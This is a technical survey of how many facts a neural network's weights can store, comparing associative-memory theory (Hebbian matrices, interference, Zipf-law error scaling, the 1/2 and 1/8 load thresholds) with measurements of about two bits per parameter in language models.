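# Knowledge storage capacity per parameter: associative-memory theory compared with measurements in language models

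## What counts as a stored fact, a bit and a parameter

The knowledge storage capacity of a neural network is the amount of factual information that its trained weights can hold. It matters most for language models, which can answer a question such as "In what year was George Washington born?" from their weights alone. Researchers have estimated this capacity in two ways. The first is to analyze a matrix of weights mathematically as an associative memory, which maps each input vector to its paired output vector and keeps all the pairs in the same weights. The second is to train transformers, the network design behind current language models, on invented facts and measure how much the models retain. Using the second method, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found a capacity of about two bits of knowledge per parameter in *Physics of Language Models*.

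The published theoretical and experimental results can't be compared directly because they use different units. Theorists usually count the facts that fit into one matrix, or measure the share of queries that the matrix gets wrong. Allen-Zhu and Li count bits and divide by the number of parameters. Comparing these results requires common definitions of a fact, a bit and a parameter, and each definition involves a choice.

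### Many facts in one matrix

An associative memory works on embeddings, vectors that stand for items. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, illustrate the task with cities and their countries. Each city has an input embedding e and each country an output embedding u, and both are lists of d numbers, where d is the width. The memory itself is a square matrix W with d² weights. To store the fact that Lagos is in Nigeria, one adds to W the outer product of the two embeddings, u eᵀ: a grid whose entry in row r and column c is the r-th number of u times the c-th number of e. For F facts the matrix is the sum

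W = u₁e₁ᵀ + u₂e₂ᵀ + … + u_F e_Fᵀ.

This recipe is the Hebbian rule, which adds up outer products without optimising anything afterwards. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, trace it to work by Teuvo Kohonen in 1972. Modern models are usually trained by gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce a measure of error. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, point out that a single such step on a simple error measure produces exactly the same sum as the Hebbian rule.

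Recalling a fact means multiplying W by the input embedding and taking the dot product of the result with every candidate output embedding. (A dot product multiplies two vectors entry by entry and sums the products; it is large when the vectors point the same way.) The candidate with the highest score is the answer. This standard is lenient, because recall succeeds even with a badly distorted output vector, as long as the right country outscores the others. A Hopfield network, the best-known older associative memory, must restore the stored pattern itself, which is harder.

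In *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories*, Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti (2024) use a single matrix to model memory in transformers, based on earlier findings that some transformer layers behave like stores of key-value pairs. They prefer to see a transformer as a combination of many such memories rather than as one big matrix, so a result about one matrix is not directly comparable to a measurement on a full model.

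### How a third fact goes wrong

Embeddings of width two are enough to show the problem. The numbers below are this report's own calculation. Let the cities have the embeddings Lagos (1, 0), Osaka (0, 1) and Lima (0.6, 0.8), and the countries Nigeria (1, 0), Japan (0, 1) and Peru (−0.6, 0.8). All six vectors have length one.

With only Lagos and Osaka stored, W has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it returns every vector unchanged. Lagos gives Nigeria a score of 1, Japan 0 and Peru −0.6. Osaka gives Nigeria 0, Japan 1 and Peru 0.8. The correct country scores highest both times, even with Peru already among the candidates.

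The outer product for Lima and Peru has the rows (−0.36, −0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Adding it turns W into the matrix with rows (0.64, −0.48) and (0.48, 1.64), and the scores become:

| Input | Nigeria | Japan | Peru | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagos | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.00 | Nigeria |
| Osaka | −0.48 | 1.64 | 1.60 | Japan |
| Lima | 0.00 | 1.60 | 1.28 | Japan (wrong) |

If the Lima fact were the only one in the matrix, Peru would score 1 and Japan 0.8, and recall would succeed. The two older facts add 0.28 to Peru's score and 0.8 to Japan's, because Lima's embedding lies close to Osaka's. The error that other facts in the same weights add to a recalled fact is called interference. It also affects the older facts, and the correct country for Osaka now leads by only 0.04.

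Four weights are enough to store all three facts, but the Hebbian rule does not find the right ones. The matrix with rows (0, −1) and (−2, 4) gives the correct city the highest score for each country. For Nigeria, Lagos scores 0, Lima −1.6 and Osaka −2. For Japan, Osaka scores 4, Lima 3.8 and Lagos −1. For Peru, Lima scores 2.08, Osaka 2 and Lagos −0.8. So "how much fits" can mean how much a given rule stores or how much the best possible matrix stores, and the two can differ.

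At realistic widths, theorists usually draw the embeddings at random. According to Barnfield and colleagues, if the right answer then scores about 1, interference gives a typical wrong answer a score of about √F/d, positive or negative. Two unrelated random vectors of length one have a dot product of about 1/√d. Each other fact in the matrix contributes a product of two such numbers, about 1/d, with a random sign, so F contributions add up to about √F/d. At a width of 1,000, ten thousand facts give interference of about 0.1, and a million facts give interference as large as the right answer's score (own calculation).

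### Counting the bits

A fact that settles a question with many possible answers contains more information than one that settles a yes-or-no question. Suppose a set has F facts, each with M possible answers, and all answers are equally likely and independent. There are M^F possible sets of answers, and identifying the true one takes log₂(M^F) = F log₂ M binary digits, so the set contains F log₂ M bits. For example, a thousand facts, each with 1,024 possible answers, contain 10,000 bits in total.

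Allen-Zhu and Li define a piece of knowledge as a name, an attribute and a value, for instance (Anya Forger, birthday, 10/2/1996). In associative-memory terms, the name and attribute together are the input and the value is the output, so M depends on the attribute. A birth date in their data is one of 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possibilities and holds about 16 bits, while gender holds one. Excluding names, each invented person amounts to 47.6 bits. The biographies also state the city where each person works, but this adds no bits because the employer determines the city, so counting sentences in the training text would overstate the knowledge in it.

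The bit count applies to random facts, which nobody could have known before training. Allen-Zhu and Li note that no lower bound can exist for one fixed set of facts, since a designer could build that set into the architecture and need no trainable weights. Real facts are often partly guessable from one another, in which case they hold fewer than log₂ M bits each.

A smaller correction applies to much of the matrix theory, where each input has its own output and F equals M. The answers are then not independent, because each can occur only once. There are F! possible sets instead of F^F, so the total falls from F log₂ F to about F log₂ F − 1.44F bits. For a million facts, this is 18.5 bits per fact instead of 19.9 (own calculation).

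### The ceiling, and why it needs finite precision

Now let a model have P parameters, each stored in b bits. The weights can take 2^(bP) different settings, and a given setting produces one set of answers. If training is to succeed on every possible set of facts, there must be at least as many settings as sets:

2^(bP) ≥ M^F, and therefore bP ≥ F log₂ M.

Dividing by P shows that the capacity ratio, the bits of knowledge in a model per parameter, cannot exceed b, whatever the architecture or training method. For weights in int8, a common 8-bit number format, the limit is 8, so a model that stores two bits per parameter is at a quarter of the limit.

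Allowing imperfect recall does not remove this limit either. Nichani and colleagues prove that a memory of B bits can cover only about B / log₂ M facts. On the remaining facts, the average value of the usual training loss is at least as high as for a uniform guess among the M answers. This average weights each fact by how often it comes up.

Real numbers in the mathematical sense have infinitely many digits, so a single real parameter can store an unlimited amount of data. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, fits any dataset with one parameter. In the simplest version, he writes every value in binary, strings the digits together and reads the string as one number between 0 and 1. Doubling that number and dropping the whole part moves all digits one place to the left, so enough doublings bring any desired value to the front. A thousand values at 8 bits each need a parameter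 of about 8,000 binary digits, or 2,400 decimal ones, so the method does not reduce the number of digits stored.

Neural network theory has less extreme versions of the trick. Nichani and colleagues describe some constructions that memorise F labels with only about √F parameters, but each parameter then needs about √F bits, so the total is still of order F bits. They call these constructions unwieldy and say that training cannot find them at low precision. Their own quantised version of the Hebbian matrix works with weights whose precision hardly grows with the number of facts. This makes the matrix memory fairer to compare with real models, whose weights have few bits each.

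### Which parameters to count

The theorists count d² parameters for a single matrix of width d and leave out the embeddings, which contain 2Fd numbers for F inputs and F outputs. With a width of 1,000 and 50,000 facts, the embeddings contain 100 million numbers and the matrix one million (own calculation). Counting the embeddings would cut the apparent capacity per parameter about a hundredfold.

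Nichani and colleagues leave the embeddings out of the parameter count on the grounds that they are fixed, belong to the larger network and do not depend on the facts. Embeddings drawn at random, independently of the facts, cannot store them. Allen-Zhu and Li instead divide by all the trainable parameters of a language model, including the embeddings, which are adjusted during training. Both conventions are reasonable, but the capacities per parameter they give are not directly comparable.

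### Common facts and rare ones

So far every fact has counted equally. In text, some facts come up constantly and most hardly ever. The usual model for this is Zipf's law: the x-th most common item appears in proportion to x to the power −a, where a is the Zipf exponent. If the most common fact has a million exposures, meaning appearances in training in whatever wording, the law gives these numbers for the others:

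| Rank | Exposures if a = 1 | Exposures if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 500,000 | 250,000 |
| 3 | 333,333 | 111,111 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

The law comes from word counts, where a is close to 1. In the Brown Corpus, which has slightly over a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. If a were exactly 1, the second and third counts would be a half and a third of the first, or 34,986 and 23,324, so the fit is good for "of" and rough for "and".

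Piantadosi's (2014) review, *Zipf's word frequency law in natural language*, finds that Zipf's law holds approximately and that word frequencies also have considerable reliable structure that the law does not capture. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, fitted three versions of the law to more than 30,000 English texts, and one version passed a statistical test on more than 40% of them. According to *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws*, the frequencies of very rare words fall faster than the law predicts, with an exponent above two.

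Cabannes and colleagues assume that the inputs to their memory follow a Zipf law, and they cite Piantadosi's review for the claim that heavy-tailed data are natural for text. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) similarly describes the training text of language models as following a steep power law in which most knowledge appears infrequently. These sources support the general shape but do not establish the exponent a for facts, which may differ from the exponent for words. The exponent matters because the theory predicts an error that falls as a power of the width, and that power depends on a. In addition, the frequencies add up to a finite total over an endless list of facts only if a is above 1, so at the value typical of words the list must be finite.

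### Facts stored, bits stored and errors made

With frequencies in play, three measures of a memory come apart: the number of facts it recalls correctly, the bits it holds, and the error rate on queries drawn by frequency, which is the quantity that Cabannes and colleagues study. Take 1,000 facts that follow Zipf's law with a = 1, and suppose that a memory answers wrongly whenever it has not stored the fact. Four different memories then compare as follows (own calculation):

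| Contents of the memory | Facts stored | Bits stored | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 most common facts, 1,024 possible answers each | 100 | 1,000 | 31% |
| The 100 rarest facts, 1,024 possible answers each | 100 | 1,000 | 99% |
| All 1,000 facts, 2 possible answers each | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |
| All 1,000 facts, each narrowed from 1,024 answers to 2 | about 500, by luck | 9,000 | about 50% |

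The error rates in the top two rows come from summing 1/x over the facts, where x is a fact's rank. The sum is 5.19 for the first hundred facts and 7.49 for all thousand, so the hundred most common facts account for 69% of the queries. The hundred rarest account for 1.4%. In the bottom row, narrowing 1,024 candidates to two requires storing 9 of the 10 bits in each fact. The memory in that row holds nine times as many bits as the one with the hundred most common facts, but it answers more queries wrongly.

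The two lines of research differ in how often each fact appears in training and in how they score recall. In their main experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li give every fact the same number of exposures and measure stored knowledge in bits, with partial credit for half-learnt facts. Cabannes and colleagues let the frequencies vary and measure errors, with no partial credit.

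## Why error falls as a power of width when facts follow Zipf's law

When a matrix cannot hold every fact, its error rate is lowest if the missing facts are the rarest ones. Cabannes and colleagues build their main result on this. With random embeddings, a memory of width d can store roughly the d most common facts. If facts follow Zipf's law with an exponent a above 1, the error rate is roughly the share of queries about facts beyond rank d, which is about d^(−(a−1)). For a = 2, doubling the width therefore roughly halves the error rate.

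A matrix of width d has d² weights, so a capacity of d facts is surprisingly small. The capacity depends on how many different answers the facts have.

### Data, embeddings and storage weights

The model has N inputs and M possible answers. Each input has one correct answer, but several inputs may share an answer, as when the inputs are cities and the answer for both Lagos and Kano is Nigeria. The x-th most common input appears with probability p(x) = C x^(−a), where the constant C makes the probabilities add up to one. The training data are T independent draws from this distribution, and the error is the probability of a wrong answer on a fresh draw.

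Cabannes and colleagues draw all embeddings at random and keep them fixed. Each input embedding consists of d independent Gaussian numbers with variance one, so its squared length is about d. The answer embeddings are random vectors of length one.

Each outer product in the Hebbian sum now gets a storage weight q(x):

W = Σ q(x) u_f(x) e_xᵀ,

where f(x) is the correct answer to x and the sum runs over all inputs. A weight of zero leaves the fact out. Only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling all of them doubles every score and changes no answer.

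### When a fact survives the interference

For a query with input x, the signal is the amount that the fact's own outer product adds to the score of the correct answer, which is q(x) times the squared length of e_x, or about d·q(x).

Every other stored fact x′ adds the product of q(x′) and two dot products to the score of a candidate answer. The dot product of the two input embeddings is typically about √d in size, with a random sign. The dot product of the two answer embeddings is 1 if the candidate is the answer to x′, and about 1/√d in size otherwise. So a stored fact disturbs the score of its own answer far more than the scores of other answers.

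With random signs the contributions partly cancel, and what adds up is their squares. Let Q be the sum of q² over all facts that share one answer, taken for the answer where this sum is largest, and let S be the sum of q² over all facts. The squared interference on a wrong candidate is then at most about dQ from the facts that have it as their answer, plus about S from the rest. The squared signal is d²q(x)². Dividing everything by d gives the condition for recall:

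d q(x)² > Q + S/d.

For example, suppose a matrix of width 1,000 stores 1,000 facts with equal weights and five equally common answers (own calculation). The signal is about 1,000. Each wrong answer is the correct answer for 200 other facts, which disturb its score by about √(1,000 × 200), or 450, while the remaining facts add only about √1,000, or 32. With four wrong answers competing, errors will be frequent. If the matrix stores only 125 facts, the main disturbance falls to about 160 and errors become rare.

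Theorem 1 of Cabannes and colleagues makes this argument precise. For M of at least 4 and d above 8 ln M, and on average over the random embeddings, the error is at most

2d^(−γ) + the share of queries with d q(x)² ≤ 16c (Q + 8cS/d), where c = ln M + γ ln d.

The second part adds up the frequencies of all facts that fail the test. The factor c makes the test stricter than the rough condition above, because any wrong answer could score high by chance. γ can be any positive number. A larger γ shrinks the leftover term 2d^(−γ) but raises c, so more facts fail.

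The error is also at least one twentieth of the share of queries with 3(d+1) q(x)² ≤ Q. The two conditions agree up to constants and logarithms as long as Q is much larger than S/d. The lower bound has no S term, although Cabannes and colleagues expect a sharper analysis to include one.

Because its constants are loose, the theorem is more useful for showing how capacity grows with d than for estimating how large capacity actually is. At a width of 1,000 with five answers, equal weights and γ = 1, the upper bound guarantees recall for only about 27 facts (own calculation), compared with 125 in the example.

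### Which facts should get the weight

The simplest choice gives every input the same weight. Q is then the number of inputs that share the most common answer. If Q exceeds 3(d+1), every input fails the test, even the most common, and the error cannot fall below one twentieth. If the width is at least N, nearly every input passes. Equal weights therefore handle a long list of facts poorly.

Another natural choice is to weight each fact by its frequency, q(x) = p(x). One step of gradient descent on a very large batch of data does roughly this, since each fact enters the sum as often as it occurs. The trouble is that the most common facts now cause nearly all the interference. For a = 2 the top fact alone supplies 92% of S (own calculation), and a fact at rank x has only x^(−a) times its weight. Apart from constants, the test becomes d x^(−2a) > 1, so recall works up to rank d^(1/2a). The facts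 beyond that rank make up a share of

(d^(1/2a))^(−(a−1)) = d^(−(a−1)/2a)

of the queries. For a = 2 the memory recalls about d^(1/4) facts with an error of about d^(−1/4). A matrix of width 10,000 would recall on the order of ten facts, although it has 100 million weights.

Error falls faster with width when the weights depend less steeply on frequency. With q(x) = p(x)^ρ, the exponent becomes (a−1)/(2ρa), provided that 2ρa is above 1. At a = 2, lowering ρ from 1 to ½ (square-root weights) doubles the exponent from 1/4 to 1/2.

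The best scheme in the paper gives equal weights to the most common facts and zero to all others. A common fact's score only has to beat those of the wrong answers, so extra weight is unnecessary and interferes with the other facts. With F facts stored at equal weight and a fixed set of answers, Q grows in proportion to F, so F can be about d under the test, or d/ln d when the logarithm is included.

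The error then follows from the tail of the Zipf sum. If the memory misses every fact beyond rank F, it fails on a share of queries equal to

C (F+1)^(−a) + C (F+2)^(−a) + … ≈ C ∫ x^(−a) dx (from F to infinity) = C F^(−(a−1)) / (a−1).

The exponent is a−1 and not a, because the individual missing facts become rarer as x^(−a) but there are many of them. With F about equal to d, the error is about d^(−(a−1)). For a = 2 the constant C is 6/π², or 0.61, and the missed share is about 0.61/F. The table gives that share for three exponents (own calculation):

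| Facts stored | a = 2 | a = 1.5 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% | 24% | 75% |
| 100 | 0.60% | 7.6% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.061% | 2.4% | 47% |

Storing ten times as many facts cuts the error by 90% at a = 2, but by only about 20% at a = 1.1, where much more of the probability lies in the tail.

To halve the error at a = 2, frequency weights need 16 times the width and 256 times the parameters, whereas storing only the most frequent facts needs twice the width and four times the parameters (own calculation).

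Cabannes and colleagues also prove that no other choice of weights improves on the rate d^(−(a−1)) in the worst case. For any q, some assignment of answers to inputs gives an error of at least a constant times (d+1)^(−(a−1)), where the constant depends on a and on how common the most frequent answer is. The proof covers matrices of the form above with random embeddings, infinitely many inputs and weights that do not depend on the answers, but not matrices whose weights come from a full training run. In the paper's simulations, trained matrices reached lower errors than the best hand-made scheme, but their errors fell with width at a similar rate, which suggests a smaller constant and the same exponent.

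### Simulations with a hundred inputs

To check these predictions, Cabannes and colleagues simulated a memory with N = 100 inputs and M = 5 answers. The answers repeat in a cycle, so inputs 1, 6, 11 and so on have the same answer. With a = 2 and unlimited data, equal weights gave a high error at widths below 100, but the error dropped quickly to zero above that. With frequency weights, the error fell as d^(−1/4). When the matrix stored only the d/8 most common facts, the error fell as 1/d until the width was large enough to store all 100, and then dropped to zero.

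With so few inputs, the power law can hold only over a short range before the inputs run out. The team therefore repeated the test with 1,000 inputs and found that the curves 0.35 d^(−1/4) and 3.5/d fit the two errors well. The curves cross at a width of about 22. At a width of 100, they give errors of 11% and 3.5% (own calculation).

The 3.5 can be checked against the tail sum (own calculation). Storing d/8 facts leaves about 0.61 × 8/d, or 4.9/d, of queries asking about missing facts. Each of these queries still has a one-in-five chance of being answered correctly, which reduces the error to 3.9/d. That is close enough to the fitted curve to suggest that nearly all errors come from facts left out of the matrix, and few from interference among stored facts.

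The paper also includes runs at a = 0.5, where frequencies are much flatter. In these runs, frequency weights did better than equal weights when the matrix was narrow and the data plentiful. They did worse in wide matrices because they gave the rare facts too little weight, even though there was room to store them.

### Limited training data

A memory can also fail because a fact never appeared in training. Suppose it has unlimited room and recalls everything it has seen once. Fact x is missing from T draws with probability (1−p(x))^T, which is small if T·p(x) is well above 1 and close to one if it is well below. Training therefore reveals the facts up to a rank of about T^(1/a), and the tail beyond that rank gives an error of

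(T^(1/a))^(−(a−1)) = T^(−1+1/a).

Marcus Hutter had derived this law in 2021. For a = 2, the error falls as 1/√T. A million draws reveal roughly the 780 most common facts and leave an error of about 0.07% (own calculation).

Cabannes and colleagues prove that the two sources of error simply add up. If the memory stores the facts that were most frequent in its training data, with equal weights, the error is of the order of

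T^(−1+1/a) + d^(−(a−1)).

In simulations with a = 2, between 10 and 10,000 draws and widths up to 1,000, the measured errors followed this sum. Once one term is much smaller than the other, reducing it further barely lowers the error. The terms balance when d is about T^(1/a), or when the matrix can store about as many facts as appear in the data. At a = 2, a width of 1,000 therefore calls for about a million draws.

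*A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) adds a third term for training data that lack rare facts, which can happen when another language model wrote the text. If no fact beyond rank k appears in the data, the error gains a term k^(−(a−1)). All three terms measure the same Zipf tail from different starting ranks, and the term that starts earliest is the largest. At a = 2, a memory of width 1,000 trained on 100 million draws can store about 1,000 facts and has enough data to learn about 10,000. But if the data include only the 100 most common facts, the error stays near 1% (own calculation, leaving out constants).

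### Why only d facts fit into d² weights

Cabannes and colleagues note that their matrix with d² parameters memorises only about d/ln d associations, which they compare with a similar limit for Hopfield networks. Nichani and colleagues prove that the same kind of matrix, built as a plain Hebbian sum, stores about d² facts, up to logarithmic factors, if every fact has its own answer. Otherwise, they add, the capacity may be as low as d.

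Theorem 1 contains both results, which becomes visible when the number of answers is left open (own calculation). Store F facts with equal weight, and let the M answers be equally common among them. Then Q = F/M and S = F. Without constants and logarithms, the condition for recall is

d > F/M + F/d, or F < d²M / (d + M).

If M is far below d, the first term dominates and F can reach about dM. If M is far above d, the second dominates and F can reach about d². For a width of 1,000 the formula gives the following scale (own calculation):

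| Possible answers M | Facts stored F, without constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 91,000 |
| 1,000 | 500,000 |
| 100,000 | 990,000 |

The simulations used M = 5, so dM was only 5d, and constants and logarithms offset the factor of 5. The estimate of "about d facts" applies when the number of answers is small and fixed.

The limit of dM has firm support in both directions. The lower bound in Theorem 1 shows that a matrix with equal weights and more than 3(d+1)M facts must make a substantial number of errors. The limit of d² relies on the ceiling on bits, because the lower bound lacks the S term. With weights of b bits each, F log₂ M cannot exceed b·d².

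Capacity is low when there are few possible answers because most of the matrix has no effect on the scores. The score of answer y for input x is u_yᵀ W e_x, so W affects the scores only through the M vectors u_yᵀW, each with d entries. With five answers and a width of 1,000, these vectors contain 5,000 numbers, compared with a million in W. Any change to W that leaves the five vectors the same also leaves every score the same, so no training method could store facts through such a change. The number of facts that can be stored grows in proportion to the number of weights in use, which is Md for few answers and d² for many.

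This changes the error law when it is restated in parameters (own calculation, up to constants and logarithms, with only the most common facts stored and P standing for the d² weights of the matrix):

| | M far below d | M far above d |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | dM | d² |
| Error by width | (dM)^(−(a−1)) | d^(−2(a−1)) |
| Error by parameters, M fixed on the left | P^(−(a−1)/2) | P^(−(a−1)) |
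| Effect of four times the parameters at a = 2 | error halves | error falls to a quarter |
| Draws needed to fill the memory at a = 2 | (dM)² | d⁴ |

The exponent for a matrix thus doubles between the two regimes, so inferring a from the slope of error across model sizes requires knowing which regime applies. Some factual questions, such as a person's gender or a country's continent, have only a handful of possible answers, while others, such as birth dates and names, have many thousands. In the many-answers regime, the amount of data can also limit accuracy before width does. A matrix of width 1,000 could hold a million facts, but at a = 2 it would take about a trillion draws for those facts to appear in the data.

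Poor weighting of facts can limit storage even when there are many possible answers. Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, analyse training when every fact has its own answer and frequencies follow a Zipf law with exponent a above 1. A single step of ordinary gradient descent, which weights facts by frequency, recovers about the d^(1/(2a)) most common ones. Cabannes and colleagues found the same cutoff for few answers. At a = 2 and a width of 1,000, this is about six facts in a matrix that could hold roughly a million. Further training steps bring the number closer to d².

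### Exponents at or below one

The power laws so far hold only when a is above 1, but for word frequencies a is close to 1 or slightly below it. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, work out what replaces them in that range for a small model that predicts the next word from the current one alone. Their paper uses d for the vocabulary size, which is written V here because d is the width.

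Each word has a fixed random embedding of d numbers, and a trainable matrix with d × V weights turns the embedding into a prediction for each of the V possible next words. An unrestricted model would keep a full table with V² entries. Enoch and Dohmatob calculate the regret, which is how much the model's squared prediction error exceeds the full table's, at the best possible weights. Using the best weights separates the effect of a narrow model from that of incomplete training.

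In this solution, the model captures a share p(x)/(p(x)+ν) of what there is to learn about the word of rank x. The share is close to one for words whose probability p(x) is well above the threshold ν, and close to zero for words well below it. The threshold is set so that the shares add up to d. The optimum therefore resembles storing the d most common words, but with a gradual cut-off.

When the Zipf exponent a is above 1 and the vocabulary is much larger than the width d, the regret due to limited width falls as d^(−(a−1)), the exponent that Cabannes and colleagues found. Enoch and Dohmatob also give the constant. At a = 2, the regret is 1.5/d of its value with all weights at zero, compared with 0.61/d if the model stored only the d most frequent items (own calculation from their formula). Noisy estimates from finite data add a further term of at most V divided by the number of word pairs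 in the data.

The power law no longer holds at a = 1, where the regret is proportional to ln(V/d) / ln V if d is much smaller than V. With 50,000 words, widening the model from 50 to 500 lowers this fraction from 0.64 to 0.43 (own calculation), whereas at a = 2 the same widening would cut the regret tenfold. When a is below 1, in the limit of a large vocabulary, extra width barely reduces the regret until d is a sizeable fraction of V.

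Enoch and Dohmatob estimate the exponent a at 0.935 for WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and at 0.944 for OpenWebText, a much larger collection of web pages. They report that the predicted regret closely matches that of trained bigram models on both. With these exponents, the error of a plain memory with a sharp cut-off can fall slowly as it stores more words. If a memory for the 50,257 words of OpenWebText held the 500 most common ones, it would miss 48% of queries at a = 0.944. If it held 5,000, it would miss 26% (own calculation).

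The result does not apply directly to recalling facts, and the agreement on a−1 does not mean facts always obey the few-answers law. Squared error requires the right value for every possible next word, and a linear map from d numbers can in general fit only d words exactly, however many answers there are. Recall can reach d² facts because it only requires the correct answer to score highest.

### What changes when the embeddings can be trained

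Random embeddings are a strong assumption. Cabannes and colleagues show that if training can adjust the embeddings, it can give each input the embedding of its answer, so that Lagos and Kano both receive the vector for Nigeria. The matrix W can then be the identity, which returns every vector unchanged. The correct answer scores 1, any other answer scores less, and recall is perfect for any number of inputs.

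In the task with 100 inputs and five answers, gradient descent found embeddings of width d = 2 that gave zero error, and it did so with ten answers as well. With random embeddings and equal weights, the same task required a width of about 100.

If there are too many answers to give each its own well-separated direction, a similar construction keeps only the most common answers. The error is then at most of the order of (d/ln d)^(−(b−1)), where b is the Zipf exponent of the answers, which measures how quickly they become rare. This bound doesn't depend on the distribution of the inputs. Cabannes and colleagues give the example of news articles, which vary widely but belong to a few topics.

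In the experiment with width two, the knowledge has moved to the input embeddings, and the identity matrix in the middle holds none of it. The embeddings contain 200 numbers, and 100 facts with five possible answers each amount to 232 bits, or 1.2 bits per number (own calculation). Counting only the matrix's four weights would give an absurd capacity of 58 bits per parameter, so trained embeddings belong in the parameter count, as in the measurements of Allen-Zhu and Li.

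Cabannes and colleagues doubt that real transformers can make full use of this solution. Many parts of a transformer share the same embeddings and need them for different relations. If the vector for Lagos equaled the vector for Nigeria, a model could use it to answer which country Lagos is in, but not how many people live in the city.

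## How many facts one weight matrix can hold

When every fact has its own answer, the number of facts that fit into a matrix is almost proportional to its number of weights. Two research groups worked out the constant of proportionality in 2026. At a width of 1,000, their formula gives about 46,500 facts for the best possible matrix, or roughly 0.7 bits per weight, and about 13,200 facts for a matrix built with the Hebbian rule (own calculation).

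As before, the embeddings are random and fixed and do not count as parameters. The matrix must recall all F facts without error.

### Capacity grows with the number of weights

Nichani and colleagues proved that a Hebbian matrix stores about d² facts, up to a logarithmic factor. According to Barnfield and colleagues, that factor is a constant times the fourth power of ln F.

The logarithm arises because the correct answer must outscore every wrong answer for every query, which requires about F² comparisons. The wrong answers' scores are typically about √F/d in size. If they follow a bell curve, the largest grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number, so a modest increase in d² is enough to keep all F² comparisons correct.

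Mutually perpendicular embeddings would remove the interference, but they would also reduce capacity. A space of width d has room for only d such vectors, and Nichani and colleagues note that the best capacity with them is F = d. Random vectors are only nearly perpendicular, but there can be far more than d of them.

The theorem also covers matrices of limited rank. A matrix of rank m is the product of a d × m and an m × d matrix, so it reduces each input to m numbers. It can store F facts if md, rather than d², exceeds F by a logarithmic factor. The construction projects the input embeddings onto m random directions. Dot products between inputs then have an error of about 1/√m instead of 1/√d, and total interference rises from √F/d to √(F/(md)) (own calculation).

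A two-layer memory computes Vᵀσ(We), where W and V are m × d matrices and the nonlinear function σ acts on each of the m hidden units separately. Nichani and colleagues prove that this network, too, can store F facts if md exceeds F by a logarithmic factor. Because m can be larger than d, the network can store more than d² facts, which no linear map of width d can do.

Their proof sketch starts with random weights in the first layer. The second layer contains a Hebbian sum, in which a polynomial of degree k in the hidden unit's input takes the place of the input embedding. With enough hidden units, the output for input x is approximately

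Σ u_f(x′) (e_x · e_x′)^k,

where the sum runs over all stored inputs x′. The dot product of an input with itself is 1, and stays 1 when raised to any power. The dot product of two different inputs is about 1/√d and shrinks quickly. At a width of 1,000, it falls from about 0.03 to 0.001 for k = 2. Because the number of hidden units is finite, an error of about 1/√m remains, so there is little point in raising k beyond ln m / ln d, where the two are equal. The full proof replaces this simple model with a network linearised around its random starting weights.

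Nichani and colleagues also trained both kinds of memory and recorded the largest F at which accuracy was at least 99%. The required d² or md grew in proportion to F ln F, which has one logarithm instead of several.

Because of the ceiling on bits, no design with a fixed number of bits per weight can improve on this growth by more than logarithmic factors. For facts that follow Zipf's law with exponent a above 1, Nichani and colleagues use the same ceiling to show that the average loss of a memory with B bits cannot fall faster than B^(−(a−1)). This matches the rate of P^(−(a−1)) for a matrix with many possible answers.

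### The counting argument behind F log F

A simple probability argument explains why F ln F is the right quantity to compare with d². Take a matrix that has nothing to do with the facts. For any one query, each of the F candidates is equally likely to score highest, so the correct one wins with probability 1/F. If the queries were independent, the matrix would answer all of them correctly with probability

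(1/F)^F = e^(−F ln F).

The number of substantially different matrices grows exponentially with the number of weights, d². For at least one of them to store all F facts, d² must be comparable to F ln F or larger. The ratio F ln F / d², called the load, measures how full the matrix is.

Giorlandino and colleagues use this argument to find the scale, but it does not give the load at which the matrix is full. They also point out that the queries are not independent, because they all share the same possible answers. They therefore study a decoupled version of the problem in which each query has its own list of wrong answers. In their example, Lagos and Osaka would each have a different set of invented countries as wrong answers.

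For this version, they calculate what share of all matrices stores every fact. They use the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that usually gives correct results but is not rigorous. As the load rises, the matrices that store every fact become more alike. At a load of 1/2 they differ only in overall scale, and beyond that load no matrix stores them all.

Simulations suggested that decoupling leaves the capacity unchanged. Giorlandino and colleagues trained matrices on the coupled and decoupled versions, and accuracy began to drop at indistinguishable loads. The trained weights and the distributions of scores were also very similar between the two versions.

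Barnfield and colleagues then proved the threshold for the original problem. As d and F grow, the probability that some matrix recalls every fact approaches one if the load stays below 1/2 by any fixed margin, and zero if it stays above 1/2 by any fixed margin. Giorlandino and colleagues have since proved the same threshold for the decoupled version.

### Why the Hebbian rule stops at 1/8

A weight matrix built with the Hebbian rule reaches capacity at a quarter of the best possible load because interference affects the correct answer's score as well as the wrong answers' scores.

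Both kinds of score fluctuate by about √F/d. The highest of F wrong scores is about √(2 ln F) times as large as a typical one, which comes to

√(2 ln F) × √F/d = √(2 × load).

At a load of 1/2, the highest wrong score is therefore about 1, equal to the average correct score. Below that load, a typical query still returns the right answer. But among F facts, the lowest correct score is about √(2 × load) below the average of 1. At a load of 1/8, the lowest correct score and the highest wrong score are both about 1/2, so above this load some facts are recalled incorrectly (own calculation, combining the two papers' arguments).

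Barnfield and colleagues prove that the Hebbian rule recalls everything below a load of 1/8 and state that this bound can't be improved. Giorlandino and colleagues get the same value by treating the scores as independent, and it fits their simulations.

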